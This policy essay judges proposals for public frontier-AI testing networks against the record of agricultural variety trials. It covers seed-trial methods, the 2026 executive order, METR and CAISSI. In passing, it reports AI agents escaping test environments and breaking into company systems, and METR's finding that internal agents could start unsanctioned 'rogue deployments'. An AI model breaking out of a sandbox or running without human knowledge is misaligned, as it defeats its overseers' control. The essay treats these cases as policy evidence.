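# Public testing networks for frontier AI, judged by the record of agricultural experiment stations

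## Who tests frontier AI models now, and the proposal for a public network

A public testing network is a group of publicly funded testing bodies, in different places, that share methods and publish their results. American agriculture has had one for decades. Agricultural experiment stations, public research bodies that usually belong to a state's land-grant university, grow competing companies' seed side by side, measure the harvest, and publish the results for any farmer to read. Buyers of the most capable AI models have no comparably established source of test results. The companies that build the models do most of the testing, and outsiders test largely on terms that the companies accept. A few writers have proposed independent institutes to test the models, and the record of the experiment stations offers a way to judge whether such institutes could do so.

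### Models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the summer of 2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but a year later all three may have lost that status. The company or laboratory that builds a model is its developer.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that should stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. In a common test of hacking ability, evaluators set up a computer with a known weakness and hide a short string of text, the "flag", in a file that an ordinary visitor cannot open. They give the model a description of the target, a command line, and a limit on time or steps. The model tries commands, reads the replies and tries again. It passes if it returns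 the flag. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each target several times. They also use many targets of rising difficulty. The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

That score depends on both the model and the harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits with which the evaluators run it. A model given twice as much time may find flags that it would otherwise have missed. Evaluators can also use the same set-up to test behavior, by watching whether the model stays inside the target machine, and safeguards, by posing as a criminal and seeing whether the model refuses the job.

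How models behave during such tests is a current concern. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its own models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters).

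The timing of a test affects who can run it and what its results can change. Before release, only the developer has the model, so anyone else needs the developer's permission to test it. The developer can respond to the results by strengthening the safeguards, holding the model back or limiting who gets it. After release, anyone with an account can test the product that customers use, but they usually cannot see the training data or the version without safeguards, and harm may already have begun. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so outsiders can run it on their own machines. A developer may also alter a model after a pre-release test, so a clean result may not apply to the product on sale.

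### Who tests in late 2026

Developers are the first to test frontier models because they have the models, the machines to run them and most of the specialists. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) puts the private share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80 percent, and the share of new AI PhDs who go straight into the private sector at nearly 70 percent. The second figure probably matters more for testing, because running an evaluation takes far less computing than training a frontier model. A public tester would not need to match the companies' data centers, but it would need people who know how to get the best out of a model and spot a misleading score. Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, adds that the academics who remain often depend on corporate partnerships for computing, which shapes the questions they ask.

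Some developers also let outside evaluators test their models. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do and publishes its findings. OpenAI and Anthropic let METR test models before release, and the laboratories it works with give it computing credits. Other organizations that test models without such a relationship often cannot get full access, according to Hatheway. Even an honest evaluator of this kind can depend on the developer's permission to continue its work.

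Government bodies also test models. In the United States the main one is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a small division of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It tests models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed first and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) contrasts the May agreements with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. The center works mainly on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit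 at the Worst Possible Time*. It had not resumed them by November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) appeared.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has a much larger budget than CAISI and has published some of its findings. It also tests models before release by arrangement with their developers. Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the testing bodies of nine countries and the European Union.

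Public testers of frontier models exist, but they depend on the developers' consent, and in the American case the public no longer sees the results.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order is about defending government computers, but Section 3 is about testing AI models and gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things.

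They had to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

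They also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in progress counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure. The order places the 30 days before release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before public release. The government therefore has no assurance that the model it examines is the one eventually sold. Press accounts have often described the 30 days instead as a window before public release.

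The section ends by ruling out any reading that would authorize a mandatory license. In a July briefing for Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that coverage could therefore have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if the agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't specify which organizations would do the technical work.

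On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The official would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen established that the tests measure hacking ability, but could not determine which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. On August 4 officials went over the document with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was a little unclear whether the document was final, because Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the companies as reviewing a current draft. Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details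 only to companies taking part in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then a coalition from the left and the right was asking for its release. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, so the big companies knew rules that their smaller rivals did not. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration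 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

How voluntary the arrangement is remains debatable. In June, days after the order, the government put Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security. Forlini also reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The June export controls give developers a reason to cooperate even where the order allows them to refuse.

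The framework shows that developers will hand over unreleased models to a government that presses hard enough, which is a good sign for a public network. But the tests cover only one kind of ability, and a hospital choosing between two models learns nothing from them. Outside scientists also can't check whether the NSA's threshold is sensible.

### Proposals for independent institutes

In May 2026, when the executive order was still a rumor, Hatheway proposed a network of independent research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding "separate from commercial pressure". The institutes would test models before and after release and publish both their methods and their results. They would also build public benchmarks and try to replicate developers' safety claims. They would cover data privacy, bias and the reliability of information as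 well as national security. Government and philanthropy would fund them, in part from existing technology subsidies.

The core of the proposal takes up one paragraph of an opinion piece and doesn't specify the number of institutes, their budget or who would govern them. It depends heavily on "proper access" but includes no mechanism for making a reluctant developer hand over a model. Hatheway answers two objections. The first is that outside scrutiny would stifle innovation. She replies that people need to trust a technology before they adopt it widely, and cites a survey in which 54 percent of respondents were wary of AI. The survey doesn't show whether published test results would reduce that wariness. The second objection is cost. She points to the mix of public and philanthropic money but doesn't estimate how much would be needed.

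Her main precedent is medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to run clinical trials under its rules. This precedent fits her proposal only partly, because the drug company normally runs or pays for the trial and the regulator reviews the evidence. The institutes she describes would do the testing themselves, which is much closer to how an experiment station tests seed.

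*A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age* (Frazier, 2025) does borrow from agriculture, taking as its model the 1914 law behind the Cooperative Extension Service, through which land-grant universities send staff out to teach farmers what research has found. Frazier's "AI Extension" would send university staff to small businesses to show owners how to use AI, warn them against relying on it too much, and teach them to judge competing products and recognize exaggerated claims. He did not propose that anyone test frontier models, and he gave no budget or staffing plan. His proposal is still relevant to testing because extension agents need results to pass on. In farming, experiment stations produced those results. If a shopkeeper asked an AI extension agent which of two models is more reliable, the agent would at present have to rely mostly on the developers' own results.

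The most detailed of the three plans is Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026. Liu objected that under the executive order the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it. She would bring in existing federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. Liu named candidate institutions and a division of labor, which Hatheway and Frazier did not. But her assessors would serve a classified process, federal agencies would keep the final decision, and AI buyers would still have no table of results to read.

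### The argument from agriculture

None of these writers sets out in full the case that the seed trials suggest. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Buyers of a product, and the public, need tests of it that its maker does not control.
2. Public stations have supplied such tests for seed.
3. Frontier AI models are similar to seed in the respects that matter for such testing.
4. So a network of public stations could supply such tests for frontier AI models.

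Premise 1 is plausible. Someone could object that developers have strong reasons to find dangerous faults, and that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins of July 2026, but an outsider cannot tell whether a developer that reports no problems has had none. The premise also combines two needs that may diverge. A farmer wants to know which variety will do best in his county, and an AI buyer has a similar question. The public, which may never buy the product, wants to know whether a model could help someone attack a water utility. Seed trials developed to answer the buyer's question, so their success is weaker evidence that testing can answer the public's question, where the full answer may be unsafe to publish.

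Premise 2 is a matter of historical record. The conclusion is only that a network could do the work; a single national institute or private auditors might do it better. Most of the doubt therefore falls on premise 3. Models differ from seed in many ways, but the differences that matter are those that would stop a station from doing for models what it does for seed. These differences concern five conditions.

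A station is independent if nobody with a stake in the result controls which tests it runs, what it concludes or whether it publishes. The obvious threat to independence is the model's maker, but a government that wants its national industry to look good can also be a threat.

Access means that a station can get the product in the form the test requires, even if the maker doesn't want it to. An agricultural station that has seed can plant it, but most frontier models stay on computers that the developer controls, and the developer can close a tester's account.

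Funding has to be large enough for the work and steady enough to last through a bad budget year, and it must not depend on favorable results. An AI tester that loses its funding and shuts down for a year may miss a generation of models.

Coordination means dividing the work and agreeing on methods, so that ten stations do not all run the same easy test while a harder one goes undone. Someone needs the authority to arrange this, but Hatheway did not assign that authority to anyone.

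Comparability means that readers can compare a figure from one station with a figure from another. In seed trials, soil and weather differ from place to place, so stations grow a well-known variety, the check, in every trial to link the results. In AI testing, differences in the harness, such as time limits and tools, can also affect scores. If one laboratory gives a model an hour and a full set of tools, and another gives a different model ten minutes and only a command line, the gap between their scores may mostly reflect the test conditions rather than the models.

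## How experiment stations and official variety trials work

Three federal laws built the system that tests American seed. The Morrill Act of 1862 created the land-grant universities to teach agriculture and other practical subjects. States could spend its endowment on running a college but not on land or buildings, so towns often bid against each other to host one. *Local Effects of Land Grant Colleges on Agricultural Innovation and Output* (Andrews 2021) reports that towns in the Dakota Territory could not agree and drew lots instead. The Hatch Act of 1887 established experiment stations at these universities and paid directly for agricultural research. The Smith-Lever Act of 1914, which Frazier uses as a model for AI, added the extension service.

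Federal, state and university bodies still share the work. The US Department of Agriculture distributes the Hatch Act money, which supports stations in all 50 states, according to Lawrence's *Celebrating the Hatch Act and Agricultural Experiment Stations*. State and local governments add their own funds. The universities employ the scientists, run the fields and publish the results. The department also does some specialist work. For example, one of its laboratories mills grain from Ohio's wheat trial to measure the flour.

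Stations do more than test seed. Lawrence's examples of recent work include sensors that monitor the health of dairy cows and insecticide-treated nets that protect orchards. *Company Participation in Soybean Variety Testing Programs in Illinois* (Li, 2022) reports that the University of Illinois has run a statewide testing service since 1934. The role of such trials has changed as companies have taken over plant breeding, and soybean trials now largely compare products that companies want to sell. Private varieties covered 8 percent of American soybean land in 1980 and 70 to 90 percent by 1997.

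### Why farmers want an outside test

A seed company usually knows more about its seed than the farmer who buys it. For example, almost all soybean varieties resistant to the soybean cyst nematode, a microscopic worm that feeds on the roots, descend from one breeding line and carry 7 to 10 copies of the same resistance gene. Tylka (2022), who runs Iowa State University's trials of these soybeans, writes in *SCN-resistant Variety Trial Information Estimated to Have Provided Over $200 Million* that varieties with more copies control the worm better, but companies either don't know the number or don't report it. Farmers can't easily judge the resistance by looking at the crop, because the symptoms are hard to see. A farmer who buys a weakly resistant variety may blame the poor harvest on the weather.

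A farmer's experience of one season is weak evidence even about yield, which is easy to measure. Suppose a farmer switches to a new corn hybrid and harvests 20 bushels an acre more than the year before. The seed may be better, or the rain may have come at the right time. In the *2025 Ohio Corn Performance Test* (Minyo, Lowe and Ortez, 2025), average yields ranged from 153 bushels an acre at one site to 301 at another. Differences that large between sites can easily hide a 20-bushel difference between hybrids.

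Testing for more seasons would help, but it takes time. The *2026 Michigan State Wheat Performance Trials* (Pennington, Olson and colleagues, 2026) advises growers to use at least three years of data. *Estimating the Value of Innovation and Extension Information* (Lee and Moschini, 2020) found that the soybean varieties Iowa and Illinois farmers bought had an average market life of about seven years, and that their appeal fell noticeably from the fourth year. A farmer who spent three years trying out a variety would begin to trust it just as better ones were replacing it. A public trial can compare dozens of varieties in the same season, including some that are not yet on sale.

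### One wheat trial, from entry form to table

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln tests winter wheat every year. The trial harvested in July 2026 began the previous August, when CropWatch, the university's crop news site, called for entries in *2025 Wheat Variety Trial Results Now Available for Nebraska Growers* (2025). Growers and seed companies had until August 15 to send in a form, with a fee for each site, and until August 22 to deliver seed. The university grew each entry at every site in its region, so a company could not enter a variety only where it expected to win.

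Companies don't fully control which varieties theirs are compared with. In Alabama's official trials, companies choose which of their own varieties to enter, and researchers then add others for comparison, according to Alabama Extension. The Nebraska site near North Platte had 37 entries. Most came from seed companies and other outside suppliers, but 12 were the university's own experimental lines. The university was competing in a trial it also ran, which is an obvious problem for independence.

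The researchers also planted three checks. One was Turkey, a wheat that immigrants from Russia probably brought to Kansas in the 1870s. By 1919 it was the most widely planted wheat in the United States, according to Andrews.

The *Ohio Wheat Performance Test, 2026* (Hankinson, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) describes a common layout, the randomized complete block design. Researchers divide the field into blocks and plant every variety once in each block, in random order. With four blocks, each variety has four plots, so its result doesn't depend on a single plot that might have unusually good or bad soil. If one end of the field is wetter, every variety has a plot there. The random order also prevents anyone from giving a favorite variety the best ground.

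Trials do not always hold everything except the variety constant. In Michigan's wheat trial, researchers standardized the seeding rate but let each supplier choose the chemical treatment on its seed. In Ohio's corn test, companies choose the planting density for each hybrid. This can be fairer to a hybrid that does best when crowded, but the result then depends partly on the company's choice. AI testers similarly have to decide whether a developer may choose the prompts and tools for its own model.

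Farmers can inspect the plots before harvest. Staff mark them with the variety names about a week before a public field day, according to Nebraska Extension's *2026 Wheat Variety Tours scheduled for June* (2026). Creech and Easterly (2026) reported in *UNL Adjusts 2026 Wheat Variety Tour Schedule Due to Drought* that by late May, drought and freezes had led Nebraska's program to abandon its trials in Scotts Bluff and Kimball Counties and the wheat at a research station near Sidney. They warned that the program might leave other sites unharvested if the data would not meet its standards. In Michigan, Pennington and colleagues withheld the results from Monroe County after combine errors and then rain delayed the harvest, but they reported results from Allegan County, where harvest also took more than one day.

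The North Platte plots survived and were harvested on July 8. In trials like this one, a small combine weighs the grain from each plot and measures its moisture. Researchers adjust the yield to a standard moisture content because wet grain weighs more. Nebraska uses 12 percent for wheat, while Ohio and Michigan use 13.5 percent, so readers need to convert yields before comparing Nebraska with either state. A Nebraska yield of 69.4 bushels would be about 70.6 on the Ohio scale.

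The next step is to average the plots of each variety and work out which differences are large enough to take seriously. At Penn State, researchers first use an analysis of variance, which checks whether varieties differ by more than the variation among plots would explain. If they do, the researchers calculate the least significant difference, according to Penn State Extension's *Penn State Field and Forage Crops Official Variety Testing Program*. This is the smallest gap between two varieties that a trial can distinguish from chance:

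least significant difference = *t* × standard error of the difference between two averages

The factor *t* depends on the confidence level and the amount of data. At 90 percent confidence it is about 1.66 for a trial of this size. The standard error in the Nebraska table is 2.8 bushels, which gives a least significant difference of about 4.6 bushels.

CropWatch published the results with every variety's name and supplier. These are four of the table's 40 lines, without the column for grain size:

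| Variety | Supplier | Yield (bushels per acre) | Test weight (pounds per bushel) | Protein (%) | Height (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS Tradition | Kansas Wheat Alliance | 69.4 | 61.3 | 8.0 | 25.7 |
| KS Bill Snyder | Kansas Wheat Alliance | 65.6 | 61.7 | 8.0 | 22.4 |
| WB4347 | WestBred | 64.1 | 61.9 | 9.7 | 25.3 |
| Turkey | Check | 53.2 | 60.7 | 9.9 | 31.1 |

KS Tradition, on the first line, yielded 69.4 bushels an acre, the most at the site. Each bushel weighed 61.3 pounds, the grain was 8.0 percent protein, and the plants were a little over two feet tall. KS Bill Snyder yielded 3.8 bushels less, which is within the 4.6-bushel limit, so the trial does not show that KS Tradition is better. The top six varieties are too close to separate from the leader. WB4347 is 5.3 bushels behind, which counts as a real difference, but it has clearly more protein. A farmer whose buyer pays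 extra for protein might reasonably choose it.

The 90 percent figure means that two equally good varieties would still differ by 4.6 bushels or more by chance in about one comparison in ten. The table's 40 varieties make 780 possible pairs, so some of the gaps that pass the test are probably luck. Results from a single site can also mislead. The experimental line NE22172 came fifth near North Platte, only 2.9 bushels behind KS Tradition, but was 13 bushels behind it in CropWatch's averages for three counties.

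Official trials also help the companies that enter them decide which experimental lines to release, according to Alabama Extension. In Michigan, 77 of the 129 entries were experimental, and Pennington and colleagues did not print the data for every entry. An experimental line is the closest thing in a seed trial to an unreleased AI model. Seed companies enter these lines voluntarily, and even pay to do so, because they want to know how their products compare with their rivals' products. AI developers might have a similar reason to cooperate with a public network, at least for tests of how well their models work.

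### Evidence that the system works

The stations' early research seems to have helped nearby farmers. Kantor and Whalley (2019), in *Research Proximity and Productivity*, studied stations that opened at existing colleges in the late nineteenth century, which helps separate the station's effect from the college's. Being close to a new station affected farmland productivity for about 20 years, but the effect then declined and is largely absent today. Kantor and Whalley attribute the decline to extension programs, cars and telephones, which made it easier for discoveries to reach distant farms.

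If that is right, the fading effect is a sign of success, because farmers everywhere now benefit. But comparing farms near the stations with farms farther away can't measure a benefit that reaches both equally. The comparison also covers everything the stations did, from fertilizer research to plant breeding, not just variety trials.

Andrews found less benefit to farming when he compared counties that received a land-grant college with counties that narrowly missed getting one. The college counties later produced many more patents and were about five times as likely to introduce a new wheat variety, but the effects on crop yields and farm output were modest and imprecise. Turkey wheat covered almost 30 percent of the country's wheat acreage in 1919, while Poole, the most popular variety from a land-grant station, covered about 3.5 percent. Andrews suggests that the colleges' innovations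 either spread well beyond their own counties or were not very useful to local farmers.

His evidence is mainly about invention, though. A station that never breeds a popular wheat can still be useful as a tester if it shows farmers which of the available varieties do well.

The most direct evidence on testing comes from Iowa State University's nematode trials. Each year the university grows more than 100 nematode-resistant soybean varieties at up to nine sites, where researchers measure the yield and count the nematode eggs left in the soil. Soybean growers fund the work through an industry levy, and since 2010 the university has mailed the results to farmers in Iowa and northern Illinois.

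Lee and Moschini (2022), in *On the value of innovation and extension information*, combined the trial results with records of farmers' seed purchases from 2011 to 2016. They used a nested logit model, a statistical model of choice in which a farmer first chooses between corn and soybeans and then, within soybeans, picks a variety. The model estimates how strongly price and other features affect what farmers buy. The value of a feature in dollars is then a simple ratio:

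willingness to pay = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of a one-dollar price cut

If a good trial result attracts as many buyers as a price cut of $2 an acre, farmers are willing to pay $2 an acre more for a variety with that result.

Li cites this study for the finding that farmers would pay $7 an acre more for top-performing, university-tested varieties than for untested resistant ones. The figure probably comes from two estimates that Temple reports in *Soybean Cyst Nematode-Resistant Varieties Deliver Millions in Value*. Farmers would pay $2.69 an acre for any resistant variety and up to $9.62 for one that ranked in the top half of the trials for both yield and resistance, a difference of $6.93. So farmers would pay the extra $7 only for a variety that did well in the trials.

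The size of the benefit is uncertain. In their 2020 working paper, Lee and Moschini estimated that farmers would pay only $0.75 an acre for the fact that a resistant variety had been tested, plus $1.36 if its yield was above the median, and nothing more for a good nematode-control score. They put the total value of resistant varieties and the trials at about $140 million, with more than two-thirds going to seed suppliers. In the published version, the total was $478 million, and two-thirds went to farmers. The difference in area can't explain the larger total, because the published study covered only northern Illinois while the working paper covered the whole state, so the choice of model must matter a great deal.

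Tylka reports that the trial information was worth up to $205 million to the farmers who used it. The $478 million figure also includes the value of having resistant seed at all, which comes from breeding as well as testing.

Even the premium for good performers may not be entirely due to the trials. A variety that yields well in a trial probably also yields well on farms, so some farmers could have heard about it from a neighbor or a seed dealer, and purchase records don't show who read the university's report. The study also doesn't compare public trials with equally careful private ones, so we can learn little from it about whether the tester needs to be public. Still, it is the best evidence here that buyers respond to the kind of information trials produce.

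However, many farmers make little use of the extension service that is supposed to bring them this information. *Extension's role in disseminating information about climate change to agricultural stakeholders* (Prokopy, Carlton and colleagues, 2015), as cited by Li, found that about 40 percent of corn producers either had no contact with extension or said it had no influence on their decisions. The figure appears to come from a 2012 survey of 4,778 medium- and large-scale Midwestern corn producers. Family members, chemical and seed dealers, and crop advisers had more influence than extension.

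The survey covered farming practices and strategies in general, so it does not show how many farmers ignore variety trials. A farmer who never speaks to an extension agent may still look up the yield tables, or buy from a dealer who has read them. But a dealer has seed to sell and may pass on only the favorable results. A public AI testing network could have the same problem if most buyers learned of its findings through the developers' sales staff.

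## What makes a tester independent

No seed company controlled Nebraska's wheat trial, but the university that ran it had 12 of its own lines in the field. Whether such a trial counts as independent depends on which kind of influence the reader is worried about. Six questions help to separate the kinds:

1. Who pays the tester?
2. Who selects it for the job?
3. Who chooses what it tests?
4. Who can stop it from publishing?
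5. Who can dismiss its head?
6. Does it have a product or policy of its own to favor?

A tester can do well on some of these and badly on others. ABC News contrasts AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The agency sells no cars, but the president can dismiss its head. A company hires and pays its financial auditor but can't rewrite the auditor's opinion. Soybean growers fund Iowa State's nematode trials, and they lose out if a weak variety looks strong.

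Payment affects a tester's results only through decisions the payer can make, such as hiring a different tester next time or withholding a report. It is fairly harmless if the money arrives whatever the tester finds and the payer has no say in the work. A tester that accepts no money can still be dependent if a company can take away something else the tester needs.

Control over publication is harder for outsiders to notice. Suppose ten evaluators test a model, three find a serious fault, and the developer can block any report. Readers may then see seven clean reports, all honest, and have no way of knowing about the other three.

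### Seed-company money and university varieties

Seed companies and public stations have had close ties since the early days of hybrid corn. Henry A. Wallace, later vice president of the United States, began breeding corn near Des Moines in 1913, when many land-grant colleges were also starting hybrid programs. He played a key role in creating the Iowa Corn Yield Test, which Iowa State College sponsored and the state's experiment station helped set up. In 1924 his Copper Cross became the first hybrid to win the test. Two years later he founded the company that became Pioneer, according to Farm Progress' *How universities, seed companies jointly drive crop progress*.

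Wallace helped create the corn test, won it, and then went into the seed business. Many people then objected to including hybrids, because hybrid seed was difficult to produce, while farmers could save and replant seed from ordinary corn. The organizers compromised by separating the two kinds. This was probably a fair way to choose a winner of each kind, but a farmer deciding whether to switch to hybrids needed to compare the two. Wallace kept publishing results that showed the hybrids' advantage.

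Corteva, which now owns Pioneer, enters university variety trials in several states and also helps to fund university research. The research funding is more worrying for independence. Trial rules can set the same entry fee for every company, but a company decides on each university's grant separately and could decline to renew one after a bad year in the trials. Farm Progress doesn't report that Corteva has ever done this.

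*Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet, 2016) examined 672 articles on crops genetically modified to produce their own insecticide, and found that 40 percent had ties to companies that sell such crops. Results favorable to the companies were 50 percent more frequent in the articles with ties than in those without.

An earlier and smaller study suggests that employment matters more than funding. *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (Diels, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 94 articles on the health risks and nutritional value of genetically modified products. Articles by authors affiliated with industry were much more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Industry funding alone had no detectable association with the conclusions, although a sample of 94 could easily miss a moderate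 one.

Neither study shows that funding changed anyone's results. Companies may prefer to fund questions where they already expect favorable answers, which would produce the same pattern even if every researcher were honest. The pattern would still mislead someone who read only the published articles, because nobody would have asked the questions likely to have unfavorable answers.

These findings probably overstate the danger for variety trials. A researcher writing an article chooses the question, the analysis and the wording of the conclusion. A variety trial's fixed layout and random order leave less room to favor a sponsor out of gratitude, but they leave some. Nebraska's program decided for itself which drought-damaged sites to abandon, and a dishonest program could use the same discretion to drop a site where its sponsor's varieties had done badly. Standards for abandoning a site,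 published before planting, would make this harder.

AI evaluations also vary in how many choices they leave to the evaluator. An evaluator running a fixed set of hacking tasks with a fixed harness has few choices to make once the test begins. Ties to the developer matter more when the evaluator must judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, because that judgment involves many more choices.

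A university's interest in its own varieties is a separate problem. Near North Platte in 2026, a Kansas variety beat all of the University of Nebraska's own lines, and the university published the table, though one table can't rule out subtle favoritism. Breeders also have a reason to want honest data, because a flattering trial could lead them to release a poor wheat. That reason weakens once a variety is on sale and the university earns royalties from it. A university that both trained AI models and tested other people's would face the same temptation to favor its own. It could at least label its own entries, as Nebraska does, or let another station test them.

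### Evaluators that developers choose

Caroline Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia argue in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that claims about AI safety "rely entirely" on tests by developers or by outside evaluators the developers choose. They want a federal clearinghouse to assign the evaluators instead. Letting developers choose can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. If some evaluators are stricter than others, a developer will be tempted to pick the most lenient, and the strict ones may soften their standards to stay in business.

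Garcia and Siegel Singh's "entirely" is too strong. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. All three covered Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose developers publish the weights, so METR could test them without asking permission. Garcia and Siegel Singh's claim is much closer to the truth for unreleased models.

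METR also shows why payment is only one of the questions. It does not accept compensation for its evaluations. METR reports that its money comes from donors, including foundations and the UK AISI, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. But it accepts computing credits from AI companies, which it describes as "significant free tokens". Tokens are the fragments of text that developers count to measure and bill the use of a model.

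METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. She also wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. METR can no longer accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why donate?*.

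METR's dependence on developers for access to unreleased models is probably a bigger problem than the free tokens. A donor could give METR the money to buy tokens, but nobody outside a developer can buy access to a model that the developer has not released. METR needs the companies' goodwill to get that access, and its own account of a pilot assessment in early 2026 shows the effects.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' "raw chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also supplied unpublished information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four. The companies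 had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before that company approved the release of confidential details, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Companies could remove confidential details, and METR disclosed a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

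The last restriction would ruin a variety trial, since farmers read the tables to find out which company's seed is better. METR was instead assessing the danger across the industry, and its dependence on the companies' goodwill did not stop it from reaching an unwelcome conclusion. It found that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these very robust. The need for goodwill seems to have limited METR's freedom to rank the companies more than its freedom to criticize them as a group.

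Readers know about these limits because METR disclosed them, but they may not know everything relevant. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which covers information about METR's funding and its relationships with laboratories. Some secrecy is fair in exchange for access to unreleased models, but a public network could reasonably insist that every agreement with a developer be open to inspection.

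The federal government funds CAISI, so it doesn't need donors. However, Hatheway points out that the center has described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, and she concludes that its evaluations, however rigorous, are not independent of industry influence. The description alone doesn't prove that, and developers may reveal more to an office they regard as a partner. But the same office has to maintain voluntary agreements with developers and tell them when their models are dangerous. A developer that dislikes such a finding can end its agreement. A public network could give the two jobs to different bodies, so that the people who negotiate access don't decide what the test report contains.

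### CAISSI and the White House

A tester that no company can influence may still answer to a government that is in a dispute with a developer or has other reasons to prefer one result. CAISSI ran into problems of this kind in 2026.

In April the administration hired a director, Collin Burns, and removed him within days. The Ukrainian-language *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Sizov, 2026) reports that, according to the Washington Post's sources, officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. A recent employee of a company might be a poor choice to oversee tests of its models, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule could have excluded him from the start. But if the sources are right, officials removed him over the quarrel with Anthropic, and the next director had reason to think a similar dispute could lead to their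 own removal.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, head of the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports. In November, it still had no permanent director.

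The reporting line changed too. In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited the two men to co-manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents about the testing framework.

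On November 8 the Associated Press gave a slightly different account, which ABC News carried. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement is difficult to check because there may be no published order stating who can instruct whom.

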